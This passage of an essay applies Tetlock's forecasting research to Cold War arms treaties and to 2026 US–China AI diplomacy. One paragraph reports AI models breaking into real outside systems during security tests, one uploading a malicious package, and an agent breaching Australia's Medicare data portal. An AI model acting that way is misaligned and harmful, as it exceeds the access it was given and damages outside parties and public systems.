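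The committee was also interested in arms talks. *Behavior, society, and nuclear war* (1989), which Tetlock co-edited for the committee, reviewed research on how leaders behave in crises, why great powers go to war and how security negotiations work.

Philip Tetlock recalls in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview with Nathan Labenz, that neither the liberals nor the conservatives of the early 1980s had expected Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards the conservatives said that Reagan had driven Moscow to change, and the liberals said that the failing Soviet economy would have forced the change anyway. Nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way. Tetlock was struck by how easily both camps could explain what neither had foreseen, and he decided to track experts' forecasts over time.

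According to *Ignore confident forecasters* (Brand, 2007), he borrowed the term "outcome-irrelevant learning structure" for this situation, in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens. A hawk can conclude that pressure works if Moscow makes a concession, and that more pressure is needed if it refuses.

This research has less to do with the arms control agreements than the story suggests. Tetlock remembers people asking in the 1980s, "Will there be another arms control treaty?" But when he describes what experts missed, he talks about the reforms and the end of the Soviet Union. The example questions he and his reviewers give are about elections, inflation, wars and whether Gorbachev would stay in office.

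Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton in 2017 that his first forecasting exercises began before Gorbachev became General Secretary. Those exercises were small, and he told Labenz that his main book drew on large collections of forecasts from 1988 and 1992. Reagan and Gorbachev had already signed the INF Treaty by 1988, so forecasts from that year cannot show what odds experts would have given it in 1984 or 1986.

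Tetlock told this story from memory, decades later. His claim that nobody was even close to right about Gorbachev is a little too strong, since Archie Brown had picked Gorbachev out in 1983. Tetlock himself warns in the same interview that it is "hard to recapture states of ignorance from the past".

### Two decades of forecasts

Tetlock began by studying specialists on the Soviet Union. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) recalls that at the end of the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman persuaded the MacArthur Foundation to contribute some money, though less than Tetlock wanted. The project grew to cover many countries and ran for almost twenty years. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

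Tetlock recruited 284 people whose jobs included commenting or giving advice on political and economic trends. By 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts, according to *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007). Other accounts give a much lower total, such as the figure of about 28,000 predictions in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011). The two figures probably describe the same data, because a typical question had three possible answers and the experts had to give a probability for each.

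Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, explains how the questions worked. An expert might have to say whether a government would lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it. In another question, the options were economic growth of less than 1.75 per cent, more than 3.25 per cent, or anything in between. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Everyone answered some questions in their own field and some outside it.

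Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Someone who gives every event its base rate can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all. For example, a weather forecaster in a town with 100 wet days a year could announce a 27 per cent chance of rain every morning.

He then compared the experts' forecasts with blind guessing, which gives each of the three outcomes a one-third chance, and with simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past. He also compared them with more elaborate statistical models and with forecasts by people without special knowledge of the subject.

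The experts were overconfident. When they were 90 per cent sure of something, it happened about 70 per cent of the time. They barely did better than well-informed outsiders, if at all. Kahneman had predicted over lunch that the average expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of The New York Times, and Tetlock considers that a fair summary of what he later found. The simple extrapolation rules did slightly better than the average expert, and the statistical models did better than everyone.

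A made-up case shows how overconfidence can offset an expert's knowledge. Suppose an expert always gives one outcome 80 per cent and the other two 10 per cent each. The favoured outcome happens 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 20 per cent. The expert clearly knows something, because blind guessing would pick the right outcome only a third of the time. Yet the expert's Brier score, averaged over the three probabilities, is 0.207, hardly better than the 0.222 for giving all three outcomes equal probabilities. With the same knowledge but probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the score would be 0.187. Overconfidence has removed more than half of the expert's advantage over equal probabilities.

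### Better than chance, but not by much

The average expert in the book did only slightly better than random guessing, as Gardner and Tetlock write. Newspapers and politicians often wrongly cite the book as proof that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Michael Gove, a leading supporter of Brexit, used it to question the experts who opposed leaving the European Union.

The mistake is easy to explain. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that the forecasters often did worse than someone who treated the three outcomes as equally likely. The forecasters could do worse on many questions and still average slightly better than chance overall. Tetlock himself used the chimpanzee comparison for years to illustrate the point. He and his co-authors later complained that reviewers eager to expose false expertise had exaggerated how badly the experts performed.

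The result also depends on which questions the researcher asks. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock judged experts too harshly. An expert will easily beat random guessing on whether Iceland will soon build a nuclear weapon. If a researcher leaves out such questions because they are too easy, the experts will look more ignorant than they are.

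For the arms control agreements, the success of the extrapolation rules matters more than the comparison with the chimpanzee. Those rules predict more of the same. Someone applying them to strategic weapons in 1983 would have predicted another ceiling like SALT, or no agreement at all, and would have missed the INF Treaty, START and the troop cuts. So the method that beat the experts on average would have done no better than they did here. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), Tetlock and Barbara Mellers write that experts struggle to beat extrapolation in stable periods and guessing in turbulent ones. But a forecaster rarely knows which kind of period is coming.

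Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that people expect too much change in the short run and too little in the long run. The second claim fits the record of the 1980s quite well. The American Estimate of August 1983 was mostly right about the two years it covered, and the treaties came later.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some experts did better than others, and the difference lay in how they thought rather than in their politics, qualifications or access to secret information. Tetlock labelled them foxes and hedgehogs, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a line of ancient Greek poetry about the fox that knows many things and the hedgehog that knows one big thing.

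Hedgehogs applied one favourite theory to everything and liked the words "certain" and "impossible". Foxes drew on many sources, changed direction mid-argument and were happy to say "maybe". Gardner and Tetlock add that hedgehogs were more likely to write "moreover" and foxes "however". The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat the extrapolation rules. But Tetlock could more easily lead foxes to assign probabilities to a set of alternatives that added up to more than 100 per cent.

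The evidence doesn't quite show that Washington needed more foxes in 1983. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, hedgehogs forecast less accurately partly because they predicted too much change, while foxes more often predicted modest change or none. A good fox in 1983 would probably have given the zero option a low chance, and would have been right to do so. Reagan looks more like a hedgehog whose idea happened to come partly true. He kept to the same simple proposal for six years and wanted to abolish nuclear weapons altogether.

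Tschoegl and Armstrong defend hedgehogs in a way that suits this case. They argue that planners need to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one, and that hedgehogs' forecasts mark the ends of that range. Tschoegl, who had worked as an economic forecaster for a Swiss bank in Tokyo, suggests consulting four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic one, and averaging the six forecasts. Suppose the foxes had given a missile treaty 5, 5, 10 and 10 per cent, the pessimist 1 per cent and the optimist 50. The average is 13.5 per cent, so the treaty would still have seemed unlikely. But a planner who saw the optimist's forecast would have had reason to ask what the optimist had noticed, and an Estimate that eight agencies had to agree on was likely to leave that forecast out.

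### "Almost right"

Tetlock also went back to experts whose forecasts had failed and asked how they interpreted the failure. He published part of this work in 1998 in an article subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". These experts often said that the event they predicted had nearly happened or had not happened yet. Hedgehogs used these defences more than foxes did.

Someone who had predicted that hardliners would overthrow Gorbachev could defend the prediction by saying that the coup of August 1991 almost succeeded. Someone who had predicted that the Soviet Union would break up in the 1970s could say that only the timing was wrong.

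Such defences are sometimes fair. A forecast of a close election is not foolish just because a few hundred votes made it wrong. Tetlock faults people for applying these defences only to their failures. Anyone who says that the coup nearly succeeded should also admit that START, signed only 19 days earlier, nearly failed, and so should give less credit to those who predicted it. The "off on timing" defence also weakens the original forecast. A forecaster who may be ten years out has predicted much less than one who names a year, and should have said at the start that the timing was so uncertain.

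Experts who make vague forecasts do not need these defences. Tetlock reports that readers take the words "could" and "might", on their own, to mean a probability anywhere from about 10 to 85 per cent. An analyst who wrote in 1986 that Gorbachev might accept unequal cuts could have claimed to be right after the INF Treaty, and also if the talks had collapsed.

### The tournaments

After two decades of documenting bad judgment, Tetlock turned to improving people's judgment. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, gave him the opportunity. Those agencies had failed badly over both the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. In 2011 IARPA began a forecasting tournament in which five university-led teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to hundreds of questions.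 Members of the public made the forecasts, and each team reported its combined figures every morning.

Tetlock and Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. They set up 12 experimental conditions, with some volunteers working alone, some alone but able to read others' notes, and some in groups. By Krueger's account, the project beat the University of Michigan's team by 30 per cent and MIT's by 70 per cent in the first two years. IARPA then stopped funding the other teams. The project's forecasters also did better than professional analysts who had access to classified information.

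Four things made the forecasts more accurate. Tetlock's team picked good forecasters, whom they called superforecasters. These people scored well on tests of abstract reasoning, treated their beliefs as guesses to test, and could tell a 55 per cent chance from a 45 per cent one. About an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 10 to 12 per cent. Working in teams also helped, although the organisers had feared that team members would persuade each other to make the same mistakes. The last improvement came from the way statisticians combined the forecasts.

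That final step depends on how much evidence the advisers share. Suppose five advisers each say there is a 70 per cent chance of something. If they have all read the same report, the best combined estimate is still 70 per cent. If each has separate evidence, the combined estimate should be higher. It would be nearly 99 per cent if the evidence were completely independent and the starting odds were even. Real advisers fall somewhere in between, and the project's statisticians would typically raise 70 per cent to about 85.

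Moving the figure closer to 0 or 100 per cent in this way won tournaments, though Tetlock admits that it did "occasionally crash and burn". It could also have made the failures of the 1980s worse, because an adjustment that raises 70 per cent to 85 also lowers 30 per cent to 15. American analysts in 1988 had separate offices and sources, but many reasoned from the same presumptions about how Soviet leaders behaved. A statistician who took their agreement for independent evidence would have pushed a low estimate of the chance of unilateral cuts even lower.

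The tournaments also produced better advice than "update more". Tetlock found that some people hold on to their opinions for too long, while others change them with every headline. The best forecasters avoided both mistakes, and the project's training warned against both, because people who hear only that they are overconfident tend to become underconfident. An official who had sharply raised his odds of a treaty after every friendly Soviet speech would have avoided the first mistake but made the second.

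In early 2022 the superforecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine below 50 per cent. One miss proves little, but their explanation also applies to Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988. They wrote afterwards that a question is harder when the outcome is "largely under the control of one person", because groups are easier to predict than individuals.

### Looking 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few people to make forecasts much further into the future, in 1988 with help from the National Academy of Sciences committee and again in 1997. By 2022 all the 25-year forecasts had come due, and Tetlock and three colleagues, including Karvetski, scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

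The researchers chose questions about things that change slowly, because nobody in 1997 could have named the American president of 2022. For each of 21 candidates, mostly countries that could plausibly build a bomb, the forecasters estimated the chance that it would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

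The specialists on nuclear proliferation did clearly better than the generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They were selective in raising the alarm. When they gave a country more than a 50 per cent chance, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for generalists. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

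On borders, specialists had no advantage. They scored 0.097 and the generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the politics of secession, unlike the engineering needed to build a bomb, does not follow well-understood principles.

Arms control agreements are probably closer to border changes than to nuclear proliferation in how predictable they are. A state needs years to enrich uranium, and satellites can observe the work, but a leader can drop a condition in one meeting, as Gorbachev did with the link to SDI in February 1987. Treaties that need long negotiations give more warning, while the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives gave almost none. The study did not test forecasts of arms control agreements, so its favorable findings about specialists may not apply to them.

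The samples were very small. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of whom counted as proliferation specialists, and 34 took part in 1997, including 11 specialists on proliferation and nine on borders. Participants had little time to think. The scale had no step between 0 and 10 per cent, which made it poorly suited to unlikely events, and 65 per cent of all the answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call it surprising that they found anything worth publishing. The data are still some of the only systematic evidence on political forecasts over such a long period.

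### How small risks add up

A forecast for 25 years requires some arithmetic that people find difficult. If an event has a chance f of happening in one year, the chance that it does not happen that year is 1 − f. The chance that it fails to happen in any of T years is (1 − f)^T, provided that f stays the same and each year is independent of the others. The chance that it happens at least once is everything that is left:

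1 − (1 − f)^T

If an event has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Adding 2 per cent ten times gives 20 per cent, which is close. Over 50 years, the formula gives 64 per cent, but adding gives 100 per cent, as if the event were certain. The opposite mistake is to hardly raise the first number, so that the risk over 50 years still feels close to 2 per cent.

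The forecasters of 1988 and 1997 followed the formula more closely than simple addition, but they tended to raise their estimates too little for longer periods. The proliferation specialists came closest to the formula.

The formula makes some of the pessimism of the early 1980s look less mistaken. If Paul Nitze's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of an agreement in 1984 had also held for each of the next three years, the chance of an agreement by the end of 1987 would have been 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent. Nitze did not say this, and the real chance was surely not constant, since it depended on who ruled in Moscow. But an adviser could have been right to tell the president each January not to expect an agreement that year, and both could still have been wrong to plan as if there would be none before the president left office.

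Combined estimates can hide a different mistake. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997 who both give an 18 per cent chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007. One thinks the regime has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving, but a 90 per cent chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, but only a 20 per cent chance of getting the bomb if it does. They agree on the combined estimate but disagree about both of the probabilities behind it. If each had persuaded the other of his 90 per cent figure, they would have reached 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent.

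### Rare events

The tournaments are weak evidence about events like the treaties of 1987 to 1991. Most of their questions were about events between a month and a year ahead. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. A deep-cuts treaty that was four years away in 1983, and had a 5 per cent chance, would have fallen outside both ranges. Superforecasters may well be better than others at judging such events, but the tournament results cannot show it.

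Skill with small probabilities is also slow to measure. Suppose one forecaster always says 5 per cent and another always says 10 for a long list of events that each have a true chance of 5 per cent. On average, the second forecaster's Brier score is only 0.0025 worse, a gap that luck easily hides. It takes about 300 independent questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance, and the superpowers negotiated far fewer arms treaties than that. If the true chance is 50 per cent and the second forecaster says 25, which is also wrong by a factor of two, 64 questions are enough.

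The choice of score matters too, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. When an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who gave it 5 per cent scores 0.90 and one who gave it 0.5 per cent scores 0.99. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for possible catastrophes. This is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is again better. On this score, the first forecaster gets 3.0 and the second 5.3. A forecaster who said "impossible" would have an infinitely bad score, which seems a suitable penalty on a subject as uncertain as Soviet policy in 1988.

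Even a long forecasting record can depend on one event. In 1997 the proliferation specialists gave a 5 per cent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the generalists gave 13 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the generalists would have scored better, though neither group would have known any more in 1997. The true risk in those years may have been 5 per cent a year or almost nothing, and we cannot tell which from the absence of a war.

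An institution that has just missed a surprise may also start giving more warnings and mistake this for better forecasting. Tetlock and Mellers describe two analysts who are equally good at telling stable regimes from unstable ones. One gives many false alarms and misses little, while the other gives few and misses more. After criticism for a miss, agencies tend to act more like the first analyst, then more like the second after a false alarm, without getting any better at telling the two kinds of regime apart. After 1991 the CIA could have avoided missing another breakthrough by predicting one in every negotiation, but its forecasts would have become useless.

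In May 2022 Tetlock helped launch a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts tried to persuade one another about risks from nuclear war, climate change, biology and AI over 3, 10 and 30 years. The tournament also asked about early warning signs of a crisis, so that researchers could start judging the forecasts without waiting for the long-term outcomes.

AI systems now make forecasts too. In the 2019 interview with Labenz, Tetlock said that algorithms did badly on the geopolitical questions IARPA liked to ask, such as whether war with Iran was about to break out, but that he did not expect this to last. Present systems can read the news and reason about it, so his comparison is out of date.

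An AI forecaster can answer thousands of questions in the time a person needs for one, so researchers can check fairly quickly whether events it gives a 5 per cent chance happen about one time in twenty. But most events that resolve quickly are minor, and a model that forecasts cabinet resignations well may not do as well on a superpower treaty. Asking the same model a thousand times does not help much either, since its answers rely on the same evidence and miss the same things.

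Testing such a system on the Cold War is harder still, because its training text is full of references to the INF Treaty. This gives it an extreme hindsight bias, which a prompt to answer as if it were 1983 may not remove. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1984 and have it estimate the odds of each agreement. That would be a fairer test than relying on any historian's memory, but it would still yield only five outcomes, all closely connected and most of them dependent on Gorbachev.

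## 2025 and 2026: does the precedent make a sudden AI agreement more likely?

In late 2026 the United States and China had no agreement limiting AI, but Donald Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping had discussed the subject at all three of their summits that year. Relations had changed quickly. In 2025 Trump escalated a trade war and Beijing answered with export controls on rare earths, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). People who want an AI treaty and people who consider one hopeless both cite the Cold War as evidence of what could happen next.

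### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Six months later, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the Beijing summit of May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former officials saw these talks as a way for Washington to learn about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

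China and the United States held the first session of a dialogue on AI in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then went to Washington for a three-day summit. Afterwards the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News reported no major breakthroughs, and none of these steps limited any model, chip or weapon. Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

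The two governments described the outcome slightly differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and told reporters that both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing said "in November 2026". These differences suggest that the two sides had not worked out much detail.

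Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but he found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The history of the original hotline gives little reason to expect a quick agreement. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, nine years before SALT I and 24 years before the INF Treaty.

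It is unclear whether the promised November session took place. On 10 November Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said there had been technical-level conversations but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Xi and Trump met on 19 November, and neither the Chinese account of their meeting nor Bessent's interview about it the next day mentions a separate session, a joint testing method or a published text.

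Bessent did report one new understanding, which he describes in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first says that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes. Later he says that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, which is a much weaker promise. A commander who approved an operation in the morning and let software choose targets for the rest of the day would break only the first promise.

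The Chinese account is even vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but does not mention a military agreement. Trump said only that he and Xi agreed guardrails were good. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Both governments conceded very little, since generals seldom want to hand command to a machine and neither side can check whether the other is keeping to the understanding.

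Also on 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same statement in the same week of 1985. The INF Treaty followed two years later. But the five official nuclear powers repeated the statement in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks afterwards. Since the statement has come before both good and bad turns in relations, it should hardly change forecasts. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

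### What each side takes from the Cold War

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are among the firmest advocates of a treaty. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international ban on building AI that far exceeds human abilities. They take hope from the fact that the nuclear war many people expected after 1945 has not happened, partly because leaders on both sides understood that they would lose everything.

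An advocate of an AI treaty can fairly argue from the agreements of 1987 to 1991 that the absence of political will today is weak evidence about political will in 2030. Moscow signed a treaty close to the zero option only four years after walking out of the talks, and the two governments did not first become friends or agree about the nature of communism. The change from a trade war to three summits in about a year also supports this argument, though warm relations between leaders are easier to establish than inspections.

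Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He accepts that arms control worked in the 1980s, but thinks it did so because each superpower kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. A hundred hidden warheads make little difference when each side has 5,000, but would let their owner dictate terms if the other side had none. He expects advanced AI to resemble the second case, because a country that secretly resumed development might overtake everyone else before they could respond. He calls the odds of a good enough agreement slim.

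This is a serious objection, and the INF Treaty is only a partial answer to it. The treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles, but a Soviet leader who hid some SS-20s would still have faced American submarines and bombers. If one country cheated on a ban on the most advanced AI, the other would have no equally obvious fallback, although both would keep their existing models and ordinary weapons.

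The history of cheating also supports the sceptics. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for about two decades. It also built the Krasnoyarsk radar in breach of the ABM Treaty. Its record on INF was much better, probably in part because inspectors were watching. Advocates can therefore argue that the Soviet record counts mainly against treaties without inspection, but anyone who doubts that inspectors could find a secret AI project will think an AI treaty has the same weakness.

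Rubio gave a simpler reason for doubt when he said that China and the United States would each act in its own interest. Reagan and Gorbachev also acted in their own countries' interests. Self-interested countries can still agree to a treaty, but only on terms that both prefer to having none.

Other writers want cooperation but doubt that Cold War treaties are a good model for it. Henry Kissinger had criticised the INF Treaty in 1987. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), he and the political scientist Graham Allison urged Washington and Beijing to start talking. They also warned that companies were leading the development of AI, whereas governments had led that of nuclear technology. They added that software is easy to copy, while nuclear weapons need large, visible facilities, and that AI was moving too quickly for negotiations that took decades.

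In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the difficulty of inspection depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. If inspectors cannot tell the uses apart, they need to look more closely. But if the technology is used everywhere, a close look exposes secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. Inspection is hardest when both problems are present, as seems to be the case with AI. An SS-20 missile had no civilian use, and an inspector who counted one learned little about Soviet industry. The same AI model can be used to write accounting software or plan a cyberattack, and an inspector who could check which it was doing might also learn how to copy it.

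On this view, the modest steps of 2026 are more natural than a treaty that bans a class of AI. Governments can warn each other of accidents and compare testing methods without letting inspectors into their laboratories. A stronger agreement is still possible, but it would probably look rather different from the INF Treaty.

### Leaders and their terms

Gorbachev's arrival was probably the most important change between 1983 and 1987. Nothing similar has happened in China, where Xi has been in power since 2012. Anyone hoping for a Chinese Gorbachev would have to explain when he might appear and why he would want a treaty. In 1983, by contrast, a Soviet succession within a few years was close to certain. For now, this difference weakens the parallel.

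The case is less clear on the American side. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the United States will have a new president within about two years. Like Reagan, Trump has long wanted to negotiate nuclear reductions and likes meeting adversaries in person. He told Xi that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Reagan had said in public for years that he wanted to abolish the weapons he was negotiating about, whereas Trump says he wants to stay ahead in AI.

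Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but this is at most weak evidence against the parallel with 1987, and could even support it. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and Charles Schumer, who leads the Democrats there, called the Shenzhen summit with Putin "a historic embarrassment". But Reagan's party also lost the Senate, in November 1986, the month the Iran-Contra scandal broke. He signed the INF Treaty thirteen months later, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. A weakened president may want a foreign success more than a popular one does, and analysts quoted by Reuters thought Trump had gone to Shenzhen partly to restore his standing.

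Moscow also accepted unequal terms, which neither the United States nor China has offered to do on AI. An AI agreement is harder to reach than the 1987 one because even equal terms would have unequal effects. If American models are ahead and both countries stop development on the same day, China stays behind for as long as the freeze lasts. If the treaty instead sets a ceiling at the level the Americans have already reached, China can catch up and the United States gives up its lead.

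Officials on both sides have shown how much they would dislike this. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Beijing has refused to join talks on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, which suggests it would also resist a freeze that kept its AI behind. It has also shown little interest in depending on American technology. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, is the most advanced one that China can buy under licence, and Bessent reported few Chinese orders as China tries to build its own chips.

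The situation has one small similarity to the period before the INF Treaty, which became possible once Gorbachev stopped linking it to SDI. Bessent insists that the understanding on military AI is separate from competition over technology, and the leaders met even though the Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions three days earlier. The prospects for an agreement would be worse if Beijing had demanded relief from chip controls before discussing safety. But Bessent was speaking only for Washington, and the Chinese might well make that demand when more is at stake than a statement of principle.

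### Accidents as a source of shared fear

By autumn 2026, a negotiator could cite several AI incidents as warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their developers had told them they were in a simulation, but a mistake left them connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

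These incidents may have helped produce the alert channel. Anthropic's disclosures ran from late July to early September, and Bessent focused on setting up the channel in his meetings with Chinese officials just before the Washington summit. ChinaTechNews.com also mentions weeks of growing calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. The timing fits, but neither government has said any particular incident was the reason.

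The AI incidents of 2026 have so far done little harm compared with Chernobyl, which forced the Soviet government to evacuate whole towns and spread fallout across Europe. Even Chernobyl mainly strengthened a view that Gorbachev already held. If Chernenko had still been in charge in April 1986, the same explosion might have changed Soviet arms policy very little. Today's leaders say they want safeguards but are mostly determined to compete.

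An accident can also increase hostility. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. Reagan called it a massacre, and the Soviet delegation left Geneva less than three months later. A serious AI accident could have a similar effect if one country believed the other had caused it on purpose. Cyberattacks make that suspicion fairly likely because a victim often can't tell whether an intruder was following orders. Bessent already talks about Chinese models being used in attacks, which blames an adversary rather than describing a common danger.

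Shared fear therefore gives the parallel some support in 2026, more than it did a year or two earlier. The alert channel may matter because a prompt warning that a model has escaped its developers' control would make an accident look less like an attack. But the government receiving the warning would have to believe it, and the two governments have not yet said what it would contain.

### What a treaty would have to cover

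Negotiators in the 1980s could define an intermediate-range missile by how far it flew. They still quarrelled over the Soviet Oka missile, but both sides knew the dispute was about range. Dangerous AI models have no comparable measurement. Developers can estimate a model's abilities with tests, but the results depend on the questions, the tools the model has and how hard someone tries to get good answers from it.

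Computer chips are the closest equivalent in AI to missiles that an inspector could count. They are physical objects, and the largest AI projects need a great many of them in buildings that are hard to hide. Counting them would still leave gaps, because a country can train a model on rented machines abroad. For this reason, the new American restrictions also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The Soviet Union had no such option with its SS-20 missiles. Overall, the parallel is weaker because AI has nothing as clear to count as missiles, but it would be weaker still if AI needed no special hardware.

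Private ownership also makes an AI treaty harder to negotiate and enforce. The missiles of 1987 belonged to armies, and the companies that made them could lawfully sell them only to governments. Generals objected to the INF Treaty and then had to obey it. AI companies sell the public the same models that a treaty might limit, so they could lose revenue, and their shareholders and customers would also object. The American and Chinese governments could still compel them to comply. Washington has already stopped American companies from selling their best chips to China, at a real cost to them, and Beijing has at least as much control over its own firms. Private ownership seems a smaller obstacle than the unequal effects of a freeze.

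The speed of technical change is a bigger problem. The SS-20 of 1987 was still much the same missile as in 1981, so an offer that Moscow had rejected could become a treaty six years later with fairly few changes. The terms of an AI agreement would go out of date much sooner. Suppose each year better methods halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. By 2033, a limit on computing agreed in 2027 would allow models that would have needed 64 (2⁶) times as much computing in 2027. SALT I, which capped launchers but not warheads, had a similar fault.

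The nearest Cold War equivalent to an AI treaty may be the argument over SDI, which also concerned research with uncertain results. The precedent is discouraging because the two leaders could not agree at Reykjavik on what research to allow, and nobody solved that problem later. Moscow stopped making the missile treaty depend on an agreement about SDI, and the Americans never built the system Reagan had described. The treaties of these years mostly dealt with weapons that already existed, while the kind of AI treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want would have to stop people from making something new.

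The time needed to negotiate a full treaty also makes one less likely. The negotiators took 33 months to finish the INF Treaty after the talks resumed in March 1985. If serious negotiations on AI began in December 2026 and took as long, they would end in September 2029, eight months after Trump leaves office. At the pace of the CFE talks, they would end in August 2028, during a presidential campaign. Officials had not yet begun serious negotiations and were still discussing which subjects to cover.

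The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are a better precedent for quick action. Only a month passed between Bush's request for ideas and Gorbachev's reply. Two leaders who became frightened of AI could likewise announce matching restraints without waiting for a treaty. This supports the parallel if "agreement" includes such announcements. But neither side would have inspectors to check that the other was complying. The lack of inspection mattered less in 1991 because each country kept a large strategic arsenal and the Soviet Union badly wanted the weapons under control. Aschenbrenner's objection applies fully to an unverified pause in an AI race, since the country that ignored the pause could gain most.

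### The openings that closed

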